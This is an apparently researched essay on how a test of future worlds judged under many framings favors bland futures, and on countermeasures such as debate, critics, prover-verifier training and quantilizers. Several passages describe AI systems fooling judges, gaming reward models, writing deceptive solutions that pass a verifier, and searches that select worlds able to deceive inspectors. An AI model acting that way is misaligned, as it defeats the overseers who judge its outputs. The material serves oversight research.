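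The gain seems to have come mostly from voters in the candidate's own party. People guessed that a vague candidate from their party stood about a third of a point closer to them than the middle of the candidate's range. They did not place the other party's vague candidates farther away by a similar amount. Vagueness therefore raised support within the party by 5.3 points without reducing support from the opposition. But that figure depends on only eight of the 114 participants, seven who switched to the vague candidate and one who switched away.

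But people didn't like vagueness for its own sake. When the two candidates had no party labels and the precise one stood exactly in the middle of the vague one's range, only 32 percent chose the vague candidate. The vague candidate won 64 percent of the time without labels, and 62 percent with them, when the two stood on opposite sides of the voter at equal distances. Tomz and Van Houweling can't fully explain the difference, but they suggest that some voters see a broad position as a sign of flexibility.

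Vagueness can also hurt real candidates. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None*, Simas ran an experiment on Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care during the 2020 presidential campaign. The lack of clarity gave her little or no advantage over two Democratic rivals, hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some participants, and made people view her less favorably relative to Donald Trump. Voters may be less forgiving when the issue is prominent and other candidates have detailed plans.

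A vague speech changes only the description of a policy, much as vague wording can reduce outrage over a trade-off without changing the trade-off. But politicians might also change how they govern. In *The Politics of Ambiguity* (1990), Alesina and Cukierman built a model in which officeholders sometimes prefer procedures that make it harder for voters to work out the officeholders' goals. In some versions, officeholders benefit from this even when voters dislike risk. If real governments did the same, their workings would become harder to understand, but the model shows only that they could have a reason to do so.

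In a framing-invariance test, the search has to supply enough detail about each future for someone to check every description of it, so a future can't be left vague in the way a political candidate can leave a question unanswered. Only individual framings can be vague. An evaluator who likes a future might fill the gaps in one framing with pleasant guesses, as voters did for their own party, but another framing can replace those guesses with facts.

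### Notes that opposing sides find helpful

Some systems require approval from people who usually disagree. This is only analogous to the framing-invariance test, in which the same evaluator reads different descriptions. When several people judge one text, their verdicts may differ because their values differ, even if the wording affects none of them.

Community Notes, a program on the social network X, lets users write corrections or add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and an algorithm decides whether everyone should see it. The basic version of the algorithm predicts each rating as a sum:

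rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. The algorithm estimates all of these from the pattern of ratings. If only one political side likes a note, the algorithm mostly attributes the high ratings to the match in viewpoint, so *i*ₙ stays low. A note normally needs an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 to appear. It can reach that threshold despite some objections, so the rule is less strict than requiring everyone's approval.

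Even so, more than 90 percent of notes never reached the public, according to a Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analysis of about 1.7 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025. The share of English notes that appeared fell from 9.5 percent in 2023 to 4.9 percent in early 2025.

Some of the missing notes were accurate. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the American election for which users had written notes that the group considered accurate. For 209 of the posts, or 74 percent, X did not show a note to all users. The group chose the posts and judged the notes itself, and it had been in a legal dispute with X, so there is reason for some caution about the exact percentage. The percentage also does not measure how often accurate notes fail to appear on posts about less divisive subjects.

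The notes that do appear can be very accurate. Allen and colleagues (2024) checked 205 published notes about COVID-19 vaccines and reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that 97.5 percent were entirely accurate. A strict committee produces the same pattern, approving few bad proposals but rejecting many good ones.

These figures do not show that the surviving notes are bland. Most of the unpublished notes have the status "needs more ratings", which covers both notes that hardly anyone rated and notes that divided the raters. If a note went unpublished because few people saw it, we cannot infer how easy it was to attack.

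A more direct test, *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), used AI to search for notes that would win broad approval. A language model combined existing notes on a post into many candidates, and a second model, trained on millions of past ratings, picked the one that people with different views were most likely to find helpful. Across 100 posts, participants preferred the AI's notes to the best existing ones 75.2 percent of the time and rated them higher for clarity, coverage and context. The higher coverage ratings suggest that searching for broad approval doesn't always produce thin text.

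The search might still favor notes that only seem helpful. In a 2025 paper on letting AI write Community Notes, Li, De and colleagues warned that polished but inaccurate notes could win approval if raters' judgments of helpfulness are not closely related to accuracy.

### Statements for a divided group

The Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind, searches for statements that a group of people with different opinions can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works in several steps:

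1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner.
5. The members criticize the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised one.

In experiments with 5,734 participants in total, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Outside judges also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and fairer, which is some evidence against the worry that the winner will be something like "this is a complex issue and all views deserve respect". The successful statements took account of dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's position, and the members' views tended to move closer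 together after the discussion.

This is good evidence against the claim that any search for broad approval produces empty text. It is weaker evidence about whether the statements took a firm position, because a statement can be very informative about what a group thinks while recommending only a modest compromise. The judges were also comparing the machine with human mediators, whose statements may have been fairly bland too.

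The Habermas Machine's voting rule also differs from a framing-invariance test. It ranks statements against each other, so a draft that offends nobody can still lose to one that more members like. It also gives no member a veto.

### Why the results differ

The toll authorities changed their policy and the companies changed their wording, perhaps because each changed what was easier to change. An authority can raise a toll by a vote. A company can't simply decide to have good results, but it can replace the word "misstatement".

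A search for futures is more like the toll authorities than the companies, because it can replace one candidate future with another with almost no effort. It is therefore more likely than the companies were to make a change of substance, although the toll study shows only that policy can shift when people stop noticing a cost.

The blandness of the result seems to depend more on what judges can reward. In the Habermas Machine and *Supernotes* experiments, people compared texts and could prefer the more informative one. Voters had a similar choice when a vague candidate and a precise one stood at the same point on an issue, and most preferred the precise one. Drivers could not make such a comparison, because nobody showed them the toll they would have paid if everyone still used cash. Likewise, an evaluator who reads about Future C on its own sees nothing to show that five hundred years of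 discoveries are missing.

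## Countermeasures that change the test

The framing-invariance test accepts Future C, the comfortable world where very little changes, because the evaluator doesn't mind what that world lacks. It rejects Future B, the rich and strange one, because of one sentence about deaths on expeditions. A designer could try to correct both mistakes by changing what the evaluator judges, without weakening the search. Several changes seem worth considering, though a search can adapt to all of them.

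### Requiring something good

The simplest change is to add a second requirement. A future would pass only if describers who favor it can write at least one true framing that scores 80 out of 100. Future C would fail, since its best framing scored 60. A future that passed the original test only because nobody had an opinion about it would fail too.

This works against bland futures. It does little about harms that are hard to follow or picture, because a future can have both such a harm and an obvious attraction. It also doesn't help Future B, which meets the new requirement with a score of 95 but still fails the original test because it scored 15 under the framing about deaths.

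For B to win, a designer has to let good framings make up for bad ones. The harmonic mean does this badly here, although it worked well when Ryu and colleagues used it to combine coverage and precision in medical answers. Applied to each future's highest and lowest scores, it gives B about 26 and C about 58.

An ordinary average of the highest and lowest scores does better, at least in the toy model. The lowest score there is *V* − *c·s* on average. Because a bell curve is symmetrical, the highest is *V* + *c·s*, and the average of the two is just *V*, so framing sensitivity drops out. If the highest score has a weight of *w* and the lowest a weight of 1 − *w*, the expected result is:

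*V* + (2*w* − 1)*c·s*

A weight below one half favors bland futures, and a higher one favors futures that look wonderful under some framing. With equal weights, C beats B by 58 to 55, but B would win if its worst framing scored 22 instead of 15.

But this rule again rewards futures for looking attractive. A future that scores 100 under its best framing and 20 under its worst would average 60 and beat both B and C, even if the 20 reflected something dreadful. A search could also add a spectacular summer festival to Future C, which would give describers one dazzling sentence without changing the rest of the year. The fixed hurdle rewards attractiveness less, since scores above 80 earn nothing extra, but the festival might still get C over it. Requiring several unrelated good things would make the trick harder, though the search would then aim at whatever was on the list.

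### Requiring different futures to get different verdicts

An evaluator who approves of everything is consistent across framings. If developers train an AI evaluator only to give matching verdicts, it may learn to approve of everything. Researchers who train neural networks on images have dealt with the same problem.

In self-supervised learning, a network learns from images nobody has labeled. The training program makes two altered views of a photograph, such as two crops with different coloring, and the network turns each view into a list of numbers. Training rewards the network when the two lists match, in the hope that it will learn to ignore the cropping and coloring and record what is in the picture. But the easiest way to make the lists match is to produce the same list for every photograph, which researchers call collapse.

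Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, prevent it by training the network on three quantities at once:

- The invariance term penalizes differences between the lists for two views of one image.
- The variance term penalizes any position in the list where the numbers have a standard deviation below 1 across a batch of images. The network therefore can't give every image the same output.
- The covariance term penalizes correlations between positions, so that they don't all carry the same information.

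To measure what the network had learned, they trained a simple classifier to sort images into 1,000 categories using only the network's outputs. With the invariance term alone, the network collapsed in every version they tried. In their standard setup, adding the variance term gave 57.5 percent accuracy, and adding the covariance term as well raised it to 68.6 percent. BYOL, a rival method, avoided collapse without either term and reached 69.3 percent, for reasons that researchers did not fully understand.

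The equivalent rule for futures would require an evaluator's scores to agree across framings of one future and to differ by at least some minimum amount between futures. The covariance term also suggests checking whether an evaluator's separate scores for comfort and discovery always rise and fall together. If they do, the evaluator probably isn't judging discovery at all, and that mistake would benefit Future C.

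In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare the usual safeguards against collapse to a game of Whac-A-Mole, because a network can satisfy many of them and still produce degenerate outputs. Their alternative, SIGReg, specifies that the outputs as a whole should form a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. This is hard to check in a space with many dimensions, so SIGReg picks random directions and measures how far the outputs along each one depart from a standard bell curve.

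A year later, Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, showed that optimization can defeat this check too. They built batches of 256 outputs that filled at most 48 dimensions instead of the intended 64, then adjusted them to score as well as possible on SIGReg. Every batch passed and scored better than real samples from the target bell curve. With at most 32 dimensions, 90 percent still passed.

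Checking more directions did not help, but increasing the batch to 1,024 outputs did. When outputs fill only 48 of 64 dimensions, their spread varies by direction, and the formula puts the variance of that spread at about 0.010. Chance alone produces a variance of about 0.008 in a batch of 256, which makes the missing dimensions hard to notice, but only about 0.002 in a batch of 1,024.

Checking more directions is loosely comparable to writing more framings of the same futures, and using a larger batch to judging more futures. This suggests that a designer who wants to know whether an evaluator can tell futures apart should add futures instead of framings.

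Das and Chaudhari also argue that the target is wrong. They found that training went better without one of the bell curve's conditions. That condition would have prevented the network from giving systematically smaller outputs for ambiguous images. A rule about how much verdicts must vary could be wrong in a similar way, because some futures may really be equally good.

A search could also exploit the rule by adding a few famines to the pool, since it supplies its own candidates. A network can't do this because it learns from a fixed set of photographs. An evaluator who condemned the famines and approved of everything else would give varied verdicts without distinguishing B from C. Someone would therefore have to choose the futures for comparison independently of the search, and include pairs where there is good reason to think one is better.

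### Making an AI evaluator less sensitive to wording

Developers can also try to reduce the pressure toward blandness by training an AI evaluator to be less sensitive to framing. In the toy model with 100 framings and an *r* of 0.5, halving everyone's sensitivity raises the average value of the top 1 percent from 0.5 to 1.8.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reward models cope with small changes in wording. The researchers altered prompts and answers in 28 ways that should not change which of two answers is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typos or putting spaces around punctuation. Models that had done very well on the original questions often did much worse on the altered ones. In one case, swapping the formats of the right and wrong answers reduced accuracy on math problems from above 95 percent to 73 percent.

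They then trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring a paraphrase differently from the original answer. They kept the usual penalty for inaccurate scores, which stops the model from giving everything the same score.

| Type of question | Standard model, original | Standard model, altered | Retrained model, original | Retrained model, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
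| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The retrained model lost less accuracy than the standard model when the questions changed, even though it had been retrained only on paraphrases. But it did worse on all the original questions, and on safety it did worse on the altered ones too. Wu and colleagues note that a perfectly consistent model is useless if its judgments are poor. The trade seems to have been worthwhile here, because when each model picked the best of 64 answers, an AI judge generally preferred the retrained model's picks.

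Paraphrases only reword the same facts. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a stronger kind of framing, using moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They rewrote the scenarios to emphasize certain values, stress short-term or long-term consequences, or make an option more vivid. Three small open models changed their decisions in 22 to 32 percent of cases on average.

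Emphasizing values had the largest effect, changing 36 to 47 percent of decisions. Vivid wording changed only 9 to 17 percent, no more than ordinary paraphrasing did, which is further reason to doubt that vividness matters much. The rewrites were supposed to preserve the facts, but one turns "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate", which seems to withdraw the claim that the ideology is harmful.

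Their remedy, VALIGN, works inside the model:

1. The researchers ask the model what values guide its decisions, and record its internal activity as it processes the question.
2. They compare its activity on plain and reframed versions of many scenarios, and find the four main directions in which vividness and time frame shift it.
3. Each time the model makes a decision, they tell it to rely on its core values, push its activity toward the pattern from the first step, and remove the four directions from the second.

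The share of changed decisions fell from 28.6 to 13.2 percent in Llama, from 21.9 to 18.2 percent in Mistral and from 32.3 to 21.1 percent in Qwen. Telling the models to be objective raised the share to slightly more than half in all three. Random answers to a two-way choice would also change half the time, so this instruction may have disrupted the models' decisions altogether. VALIGN's written instruction, which tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull, lowered the share from its original level when used alone, to 20.8 percent in Llama, 21.0 percent in Mistral and 22.0 percent in Qwen.

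A model that always picked the first option would never change its decision, so these figures don't show that the decisions improved. A framing can also contain a warning that an evaluator would miss by ignoring it. The worst thing about Future D, where curiosity slowly fades, appears only in a framing about the distant future. An evaluator trained to disregard whether a description stresses the short term or the long term might give that framing too little weight, and a search would then favor futures whose harms arrive late.

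### Comparing a future with the present

An evaluator who rejects a future over one bad sentence would probably reject the present too. More than a million people die on the roads every year, which sounds at least as bad as thousands dying on expeditions. A designer could therefore score the present under the same framings and require only that a future's lowest score beat the present's lowest score. If the present's lowest score is 10, Future B passes with 15. Future A, with its slaves, would presumably score close to zero and fail.

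In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a more precise tool, the reversal test. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to increase something, such as how long people live. The next step is to ask whether it would be good to decrease it. If they say no again, they are implying that the present amount is about the best possible, and they ought to explain why. They may have a good reason. For example, people may have adapted to the present amount, or any change may be costly or risky. But someone who can't give a reason may be favoring the present just because it is familiar.

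Bostrom and Ord also designed a version that accounts for the costs of change. In their example, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a safe gene therapy would raise it just enough to compensate. People accept the therapy. Years later the chemical disappears, so everyone will become more intelligent than before unless someone intervenes. A person who would not intervene will find it hard to argue that greater intelligence is bad, since keeping the old level now also requires a change.

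These comparisons mainly protect good futures that seem strange, but they can also expose what a bland future lacks, which is hard to notice from its description alone. An evaluator who accepts Future C could consider whether it would have been fine if nobody had made an important discovery in the last five hundred years. Most people would probably say no, because there would be no vaccines or anesthetics. Likewise, an evaluator who accepts the slow decline in Future D could imagine a world where hardly anyone asks impractical questions and consider whether more people should. An evaluator who thinks they should has reason to question their approval of the decline.

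The evidence that comparison helps, such as Hsee's experiment with the music dictionaries, is indirect. No one seems to have tested whether evaluators judge whole futures better when they compare them with the present. Evaluators might also unfairly favor the present, because they know its good points without reading about them.

A search could exploit the comparison by finding the framing of the present that scores lowest and beating only that score. If the lowest score comes from a sentence about farm animals, a world where the farms are closed but a dictator rules could pass with a score of 11. Comparing the two worlds topic by topic would prevent this, but the designer would then need a list of topics, and nobody can apply the reversal test to something they haven't thought of.

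### Rewarding critics

The original procedure already includes describers who try to make a future look bad. A designer could also train an AI critic and reward it for finding the most damaging true description. This should help with flaws that an evaluator could understand but would not find. It helps less with bland futures like Future C, because even a skilled critic can report only that they are dull.

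A critic working alone could make the test worse, because better hostile framings would lower the score of a future with as much going on as B but hardly change C's. The critic therefore needs an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question or proposed action. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

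Debate changes what the evaluator sees. In the framing-invariance test, one sentence about deaths on expeditions can be enough to make Future B fail. In a debate, someone can answer that the explorers understood the danger and chose to go, and that nearly everyone in that world is glad to be alive. The evaluator hears both sides before giving a single verdict, which could easily be 70 instead of 15.

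There is good evidence that critics help people notice flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticize summaries of stories and articles. One summary described a story as taking place in a medieval kingdom, and the critic pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw the models' criticisms found about 50 percent more flaws than people who worked alone. Readers who had this help were also 50 percent more likely to find the flaws that people had planted in deliberately misleading summaries.

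Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. People found nothing to criticize in less than 15 percent of the weakest models' summaries and more than 30 percent of the best models'. Larger models were also better critics, and on this task their skill at criticism grew faster than the difficulty of criticizing their summaries.

But a model can sometimes detect that an answer is flawed without being able to describe the flaw. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers. One used the model's estimate of whether an answer had a flaw, and the other used the severity of the criticisms it wrote. The estimates worked better on summaries, and the gap did not shrink as models grew. The criticisms worked better on some simpler tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers.

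Part of the gap may arise because the model predicts a mistake in the summary from the writer's careless style, without having detected one. A designer could still use the estimate as an alarm, so that the evaluator postpones the decision when a model rates a future as probably flawed and no critic can explain why. The evaluator would then be relying on a number that nobody can check, and some good futures would be delayed too.

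Recent experiments with debate are mostly encouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training models to debate in front of a fixed AI judge slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy and produced better answers to hard math problems than training without debate. But the researchers think models will probably learn to fool the judge unless something restricts them, and they used limits of up to 150 words.

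*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped people correct their mistakes but had mixed effects on AI judges weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. The judge's advantage may also shrink as debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight methods in which debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the system being overseen grew stronger.

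### Arguments too tangled to refute

A debater can also win by making an argument too complicated for the other side to refute. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. Suppose a critic says that the ten million contracts leave people worse off, and the defender replies with thousands of smaller claims, one for each group of contracts. The critic may be sure that at least one claim is false but be unable to find it, so the defender wins if the critic has to point to the error.

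Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a way to reverse this:

1. A prover breaks its main claim into smaller claims.
2. An estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim, until it reaches something simple enough for a person to check.

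The estimator can give low probabilities to many of the claims without finding the flaw, and the prover loses if it can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power. An early version of their main theorem contained an error, which a later version corrects.

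This is a better response to illegible futures than adding more framings, because a flaw that nobody can locate now counts against the future. However, it puts complicated good futures at a disadvantage. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Suppose a future is good only if 100 independent claims are all true. If each has a probability of 99.9 percent, the chance that all are true is about 90 percent. If the estimator assigns each claim 99 percent instead, that chance drops to 37 percent. A true argument of this kind can therefore lose, and a search would select against futures that depend on so many things going right.

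### Training for answers that are easy to check

Another way to deal with tangled arguments is to train models to write clear ones. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small model to judge whether solutions were correct, then trained a larger model to write both correct and incorrect solutions that the small model would accept. They repeated this cycle several times.

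People with limited time became better at judging the honest solutions but worse at judging the deceptive ones, whose errors had become subtler. By contrast, training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions hard for people to evaluate.

Training for clarity reduced accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. According to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, the model trained for clarity got 60 percent of the problems right, compared with 80 percent for one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee instead used one model to solve each problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that was easier to check, keeping the same answer. In their experiment with smaller models, the solver scored 57.0 percent and the rewritten solutions 56.9 percent, while a single model trained for both scored 22.3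 percent. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions clearer.

A search over futures could divide the work in the same way, first choosing a future for its quality and then having another model explain it. This would help if the future has a simple explanation that nobody has written yet. A math solution can be reworded without changing the answer, but the ten million contracts are hard to follow because they are themselves complex. Requiring a clear explanation would exclude them, along with any good future of similar complexity. The math experiments also had an answer key, so the researchers could tell when a convincing solution was wrong, but there is no answer key for futures.

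### Trials and later outcomes

A designer could supplement descriptions with a trial in which volunteers live in a small version of the future for several years while other people measure how they fare. Describers would record their predictions in advance and gain or lose influence depending on how accurate they were. This would address all three properties to some extent. Residents of the dull town can report that they are bored. Observers can see that people living under ten million contracts are doing badly without understanding the contracts, and records can show a drop in average lifespan even if nobody can picture it.

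Of the remedies here, only outside evidence can reveal an error that every framing shares, as Afrin and Shihab's proof implies. Wen and colleagues' experiments also support using outside evidence, since models trained on whether their work was correct misled people much less than models trained on approval.

The obvious limitation is that a trial may end before problems appear. The spruce forests that Scott describes would have passed a fifty-year trial, since they did well for nearly a century. In Future D, if 100 people in a trial town of 1,000 pursued impractical questions at the start, about 90 would still do so after ten years, a drop that could easily be chance. In a city of 100,000, the number would fall from 10,000 to about 9,000, a clear decline, but someone would have to think of counting them.

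A trial can also be too small to reveal a harm. If the harm comes from interactions between contracts, a trial with 1,000 of them would include one ten-thousandth of the contracts but only about one hundred-millionth of the possible pairs. If futures had to pass such trials, the search would tend to find ones whose harms appear late or only in large populations.

Some trials would also be wrong to run. Even a small trial of Future A would mean enslaving people. A trial of Future B could kill some of its volunteers, and it would take centuries to show what such long lives are like.

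### Four futures and a combined test

Suppose a designer combines most of these remedies. An AI evaluator, trained to ignore changes of wording, must first show that it can rank a set of futures chosen by outsiders. A future then needs one framing that scores at least 80. It must also survive a debate in which its defenders carry the burden of proof, and compare well with the present. Finally, it goes through a ten-year trial in a city of 100,000 people. The results below are guesses.

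| Future | Something good | Debate | Comparison with the present | Trial | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: luxury and slavery | Passes | Fails | Fails | Not run | Rejected |
| B: rich and strange | Passes | Probably passes | Passes | Too short to test long lives | Accepted, with some doubt |
| C: comfortable and static | Fails | Passes | Fails if someone asks about discoveries | Not run | Rejected |
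| D: lively but losing curiosity | Passes | Passes | Depends on the evaluator | Shows the decline if someone counts | Could go either way |

This clearly improves on the original test, which rejected B and accepted C and D. The ten million contracts would probably fail too, because their defender couldn't prove they do no harm. But good futures that are equally complicated would also fail.

The version of C with a summer festival is more likely than C to pass the combined test. It passes the first part, and its residents would probably enjoy the trial. Its lack of discoveries could still count against it, but only because people already know to ask about discovery. If it lacked a good that nobody alive has experienced, such as shared memories, probably no part of the test would reveal that.

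A search could also make Future D harder to detect by slowing the decline. If the number of people who pursue impractical questions fell by 0.3 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the trial city would lose only about 3 percent of them in ten years. After a thousand years, about 5 percent would remain, roughly the share left after three centuries in the original Future D.

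## Countermeasures that limit the search

Another response keeps the framing-invariance test but makes the search less thorough. The thought experiment about siren worlds, which look irresistible but hide horrors, came with several such proposals. They rest on the assumption that worlds able to fool an inspector are rare. A thorough search would select such a world because it scores so high, but a limited search would probably never find one.

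### Settling for good enough

One proposal is to choose at random among the acceptable futures instead of taking the highest scorer. This is a form of satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. Suppose one future in a million is acceptable, and one in a trillion is a siren world that outscores everything else. A search that ranks a trillion random futures has about a 63 percent chance of including a siren world, which would then rank first and be chosen. A random choice among the acceptable futures returns a siren world only about one time in a million.

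A simpler version takes the first acceptable future it finds. If the candidates arrive in random order, the odds are the same as for a random choice, and the search can stop after about a million candidates instead of a trillion. The order has to be random because anyone who controls it can decide which acceptable future comes first.

A designer could also keep the ranking but apply it to fewer candidates. A thousand random futures would almost certainly include no siren world, but probably nothing very good either. One proposed solution is to build the candidates from real decisions. With 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as which charities to support or which of several AI systems to switch on, there are 2²⁵ combinations, or about 33.6 million. People would pick these decisions because they matter, so the combinations are more likely to include a good future than the same number of random ones.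 But the AI systems can't include one that tries to produce whatever inspectors like, since switching it on would bring back the powerful search.

Having fewer candidates provides less protection than one might expect. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of a trillion candidates scores about 7.1 standard deviations above average, and the best of 33.6 million still scores about 5.5 above. Most of the protection has to come from the decisions being ordinary.

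### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the quantilizer, a method with a more precise guarantee. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a distribution of options that people have reason to trust, such as the actions a human would likely take. It ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random.

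For futures, the trusted distribution might be the plans that a group of careful people would propose. The guarantee follows in four steps:

1. Let *D*(*x*) be the probability that the planners propose future *x*, and let *H*(*x*) be the harm in it that the score misses, which is zero or more.
2. Rank the futures by score and keep the highest ones, whose probabilities add up to *q*.
3. Choose among these in proportion to *D*(*x*). Their probabilities now have to add up to 1 instead of *q*, so each becomes *D*(*x*)/*q*, and every other future has a probability of zero.
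4. Expected harm is the sum of each future's probability times its harm. No probability has grown by more than a factor of 1/*q*, so expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what it was under the trusted distribution.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the planners' futures leads to a catastrophe that kills a million people, and the rest have no hidden harm. Choosing a plan at random then causes 100 deaths on average. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10 percent causes at most 1,000, and one that chooses from the top 1 percent causes at most 10,000. The average reaches these limits only if every catastrophic plan is in the top group. If catastrophes are unrelated to the score, the average stays at 100. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean for the top 10 percent and 2.67 for the top 1 percent.

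Taking the best of *N* random proposals limits the search in a similar way. The search can only choose a future that was proposed, and the chance that a given future *x* is among the *N* proposals is at most *N* times *D*(*x*). The best of 100 proposals therefore has at most 100 times the expected harm of a single random proposal.

The guarantee is much weaker for common faults. Suppose 5 percent of the planners' futures lack something valuable that the score ignores, as Future C lacks discoveries. Up to half of the top 10 percent, and all of the top 1 percent, could lack it. If a fifth of the planners' futures are dull, even the top 10 percent could consist entirely of dull ones. This worst case is plausible here because the test favors dull futures.

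Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the method's guarantee also depends on the direction of the score's errors. If the score can overestimate a future but can't underestimate it by more than a fixed amount, a quantilizer has the best guarantee available. If the score can be wrong without limit in both directions, the only strategy with any guarantee is to sample from the trusted distribution without selecting. The framing-invariance test makes both kinds of error. For example, it badly underestimates Future B, the rich world with fatal expeditions.

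Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, the score measured how far a hopping robot leaned forward, although the real aim was to stay upright and travel. A system that maximized the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximizer on all three tasks, but they beat plain imitation of human players only on the hopping task and did somewhat worse on the other two.

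Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that it is also unclear where a trusted distribution would come from. They warn that lowering *q* will seem to improve results while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply in a Forethought newsletter discussion.

### When a weaker search finds a better future

The earlier toy model can show whether limiting the search reduces the pressure toward blandness. Its formula multiplied 2.67, the average of the top 1 percent of a bell curve, by the correlation between value and score. Choosing from the top 10 percent instead replaces 2.67 with 1.75 and changes nothing else. The table uses 100 framings, and *r* is again the correlation between a future's value and its sensitivity to framing. Results are in standard deviations.

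| Random choice from | Average value, *r* = 0.5 | Sensitivity below average, *r* = 0.5 | Average value, *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top half | 0.15 | 0.6 | −0.18 |
| Top 10 percent | 0.33 | 1.3 | −0.39 |
| Top 1 percent | 0.50 | 2.0 | −0.59 |

When *r* is 0.5, selecting the top 10 percent instead of the top 1 percent reduces the tilt toward insensitive futures by about a third, but it also reduces the gain in value by a third. The weaker search finds a better future only when *r* is 0.8, where selection was already backfiring.

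Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a more general version. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the average value of the options above a high threshold is proportional to the threshold, even if the goal and the error are correlated. They call this the benign Goodhart's law because, as the threshold rises, the score becomes less informative among the top options but their average value keeps rising. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which rules out backfiring. The toy model can backfire because, with 100 framings, the deduction for sensitivity varies more than value does.

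Bell curves can still cause trouble if good and bad options have different spreads. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze a language model that writes *n* answers and submits the one with the highest score. If wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, accuracy first rises with *n* and then falls toward zero, because the very highest scores come increasingly from the more variable group. The turning point is roughly

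*n* = exp(*d*² / 2*e*²)

where *d* is the right answers' lead in average score and *e* is how much larger the wrong answers' standard deviation is. With a lead of 1 and a difference in spread of 0.3, the turn comes at about 260 answers. With a difference of 0.2, it comes at about 270,000. A designer would need to know the spreads very accurately to know when to stop.

For futures, the same reasoning could favor a larger search. Suppose the lowest scores of dull futures average 56 with a standard deviation of 3, and those of rich futures average 15 with a standard deviation of 12. A dull future nearly always wins a small search, so stopping early would favor dull futures. By a rough calculation, the best rich future matches the best dull one once the search includes about 200,000 of each kind, and in larger searches a rich future usually wins.

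### Heavy tails

The case for limiting a search is stronger when errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a bell curve. For example, scores from 0 to 100 might match futures' true values exactly, except that one future in 1,000 has a quirk that adds 100 points. Only about 1 percent of the top tenth have the quirk, so a future chosen at random from that group will usually be excellent. But the top 0.1 percent consists almost entirely of futures with the quirk, whose average value is ordinary. If the quirk is more common in bad futures, the top 0.1 percent will be worse than average.

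El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze a goal whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, measured with an error that follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As selection becomes stricter, the average value of the selected options rises at first, then falls sharply back to 0.5, the same as for a random choice. They suggest a rough limit on how strict selection can safely be in such cases. If the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is about 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

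These limits are much stricter than necessary if the error follows a bell curve, and they are looser if the goal also has a heavy tail. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where both the goal and the error follow power laws, the harmful effect appeared only when the search selected about one option in four million.

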